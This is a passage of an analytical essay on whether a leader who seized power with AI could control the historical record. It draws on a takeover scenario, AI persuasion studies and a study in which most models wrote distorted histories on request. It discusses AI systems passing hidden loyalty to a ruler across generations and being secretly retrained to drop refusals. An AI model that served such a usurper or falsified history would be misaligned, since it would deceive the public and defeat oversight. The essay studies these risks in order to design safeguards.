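But the effect had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the participants five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A ruler who cares about his place in history needs people to believe his version of events for much longer than ten months. An AI that talked to people every day could keep repeating that version, but nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people get tired of them.

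The experiments also concerned policies that participants could already have heard people debate. Later generations would know much less about a seizure that happened before they were born, which might make them easier to persuade. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

Persuasive AI could help the usurper's critics just as much if they had access to it. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds the strongest systems can decide which positions they argue for. A chief executive who owned the only such system could stop it from arguing that he was a usurper.

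### How long the control could last

Rulers such as Tiberius and Yongle lost control of the record mainly because they died and their successors wanted something else.

AI might remove this weakness and lead to lock-in, where a state of affairs such as one group's rule becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. An AI censor does not grow old, and if each generation of AI systems passes the same loyalty to the next, it never has to hand over to someone with different interests. An heir who wanted to honour the ruler's victims might find that the AI systems still obeyed the dead ruler. The scenario ends with one man controlling the American share of space, perhaps far into the future, while Congress and the President remain as harmless and popular figureheads.

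Any claim that AI systems would stay loyal to a ruler for a thousand years is speculative, because nobody has kept one loyal for even ten. Their loyalty could change a little each time one generation of systems trained the next. They would also have to interpret old instructions in circumstances the ruler had never imagined. If he had ordered them to protect his good name, and people two centuries later most admired honesty about the past, the best way to obey him might be to admit how he took power.

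How much this matters depends on how far ahead the leader looks. If control of the record had a 10% chance of failing in any decade, it would have only about a 35% chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the chance of failure to 1% per decade, control would have a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. A leader who mainly wants his grandchildren to admire him could then be fairly confident, but one like Taizong, who spoke of readers in a thousand years, would have more reason to worry.

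### Gratitude without lies

A usurper might not have to falsify anything if AI made people's lives much better. In the scenario, his rule brings peace, prosperity and new medicines, and he shares some of the technology with other countries. The AI Futures Project warns that a real dictatorship of this kind could go much worse and even end in genocide. But the chief executive would be picturing the good version when he decided whether to seize power.

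Someone whose child survives cancer because of a new drug has reason to be grateful to the ruler who provided it, and might still think well of him even if she knew exactly how he took power. She could only imagine a lawful government that might have provided the same drug. If he had shut down every rival company, there might be no other country developing such drugs under an elected government, so she would have nothing to compare him with.

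He would also have a better claim to her thanks than most rulers. People who take penicillin rarely feel grateful to whoever was prime minister when it became available, but the head of an AI company could say he built the machine that discovered the cure. That would be partly true, although he could have built it without seizing power.

Gratitude also has limits. People soon get used to good things, and those born after the cures would never have feared the diseases. The families of anyone he had killed would be less forgiving, as families in Kwangju were. If people in freer countries had the same medicines, they could ask what his subjects had gained by losing the power to remove him.

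Gratitude and control of the record can also reinforce each other. In the simple model, a leader had a 95% chance of success, and people who knew the truth had an 80% chance of condemning him. He needed to be about 67% confident that his version of events would prevail. If gratitude cut the chance of condemnation to 50%, he would need to be only about 47% confident.

### Rivals, copies and courts

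A leader would be unwise to count on all this. The AI Futures Project itself says that a takeover becomes harder if several teams stay close in the race. That would also make it harder to control the historical record, because his competitors' AI systems would be writing about him too, and his competitors would be glad to find something disgraceful.

Even in the scenario, the heads of rival companies suspect the truth and insist on testing his AI for hidden loyalties. The tests find nothing, and officials dismiss the suspicions as envy. But the rivals would presumably have written letters and complained to friends and reporters. A historian fifty years later, with no reason to fear him, might take those complaints more seriously than the officials did.

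Foreign governments would know even more. Chinese diplomats in the scenario negotiate with the chief executive before approaching the president, so their files would show who really ruled. A foreign government might keep quiet as part of a bargain, or people might dismiss its accusations as propaganda. Still, the chief executive could not destroy records held in Beijing, and a later Chinese government might have its own reasons to publish them.

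Old AI models are another source of evidence that a ruler would find hard to suppress. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and Waight and colleagues could still use its original version as a baseline in a study published three years later. The original's answer was plainly that China was an autocracy, while the version they had trained on scripted news answered that it was not. People who kept a model from before a seizure of power could compare its answers with those of the ruler's AI in the same way.

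But an old model contains no information about events after its training, so it could describe the chief executive before his takeover and not the takeover itself. Models also generate false claims, which makes them much worse evidence than the documents they were trained on. People also need computers to run them, and in the scenario the government gives the rival companies' computing power to his company, though an ordinary person's laptop might escape notice.

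Courts have already made private discussions of dictatorship public, as with the emails between OpenAI's founders. Powerful people quarrel often, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that no journalist could obtain. But courts can expose a plot only while judges are independent. A chief executive who seized power quickly and chose the judges would have much less reason to expect exposure in court than one whose plot failed or stalled.

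AI could also help historians find out what a ruler had changed. Koch and Posztos used a program to score every sentence in tens of thousands of pairs of biographies, which human readers could hardly have done. DiResta and Robertson examined more than 225,000 suggested edits. Historians might use similar tools to compare millions of letters and find that a supposedly old document contains a phrase nobody wrote until later. A forger could use the same tools to remove the phrase first, so it is hard to say which side would gain more. But historians have a lasting advantage, because a forgery has to withstand every method anyone invents later.

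All these comparisons needed an independent text, such as Wikipedia or a saved copy. If the ruler controlled every version, even a perfect detector of differences would find none.

### Whether AI systems would refuse to lie

Cui Zhu failed to suppress the Qi historians' record because another brother was always willing to write the same sentence. AI systems might do something similar if their developers trained them to refuse to falsify history, whoever gave the order. A usurper then couldn't use them, his best writers, to produce a false account.

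Current evidence for this hope is poor. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, collected 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they recorded a factual account and a false or distorted one that a government or political movement had promoted. They asked five medium-sized models to write about every event in eleven formats, such as museum labels and newspaper articles. Three other models then judged which account each answer was closer to.

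When the request was neutral, judges found that 11% to 32% of answers, depending on the model, were no closer to the facts than to the distorted version. One model, asked to write a label about a 1957 Soviet industrial accident in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded, described a burst dam instead. When the request asked for the distorted version, the figure rose to 81% to 97%.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. Someone may have a good reason to ask for one side of a debate, and a model that supplies it has not necessarily deceived anyone. No professional historian helped to prepare the accounts, and larger models might comply less often. But most of these models gave distorted histories to strangers who asked for them, so it would be rash to assume that today's models would refuse a ruler who asked for a flattering one.

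Even a model that refused would be in a weaker position than the brothers in Qi, whom Cui Zhu had to deal with one at a time. A ruler who controlled an AI company could retrain every copy he ran at once, without creating a visible martyr. A trained refusal would therefore protect the record best in models that the ruler did not control or could not retrain secretly.

### Safeguards that would make exposure likelier

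Archives are probably the cheapest safeguard. Libraries in several countries could keep copies of the same web pages, government papers and AI-written articles, so that no single ruler could reach them all. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the file. A historian could then prove that a copy from 2026 was the one the library had stored, so later forgeries would do less damage. The fingerprint would not show that the document's contents were true.

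A web archive is not enough to preserve AI companies' internal records. A law could require companies to send records of who changed their most capable models, and why, to an outside body that would keep them sealed for ten or twenty years. Companies would object that a leak could give their secrets to competitors or hostile states. This risk is serious, but the long seal would reduce it, because most technical secrets lose their value well before then. Evidence of a usurper's guilt would still matter when the records were opened.

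Audits for secret loyalties could also provide evidence. Rivals in the scenario get their audit only after the AI has become too capable for their tests, so audits would have to start earlier. The AI Futures Project recommends early transparency about what happens inside these companies, followed by tamper-proof oversight of all their employees. It also suggests that powerful AI systems inside a company should follow the same published rules as the ones it sells, which would leave an executive with no unrestricted system to help him plot.

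Auditors could also keep copies of important models for the kind of later testing that Davidson described. They would have to guard these copies against theft at least as well as the company does. They would also need to keep some outside the country, since a usurper could seize any stored inside it.

These measures would help people find out about a seizure but could not make anyone condemn it. Suppose archives left the usurper no control over the record, and half of later generations forgave him out of gratitude. With a 95% chance of success, he would still have reason to seize power if he valued holding it at more than about 47 points.

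A safeguard can also deter a leader only if he knows about it. A secret archive might help historians a century later, but it would not affect his decision. Governments and companies would do better to announce beforehand which records they are keeping and who else holds copies, even though a plotter would then know what to destroy.
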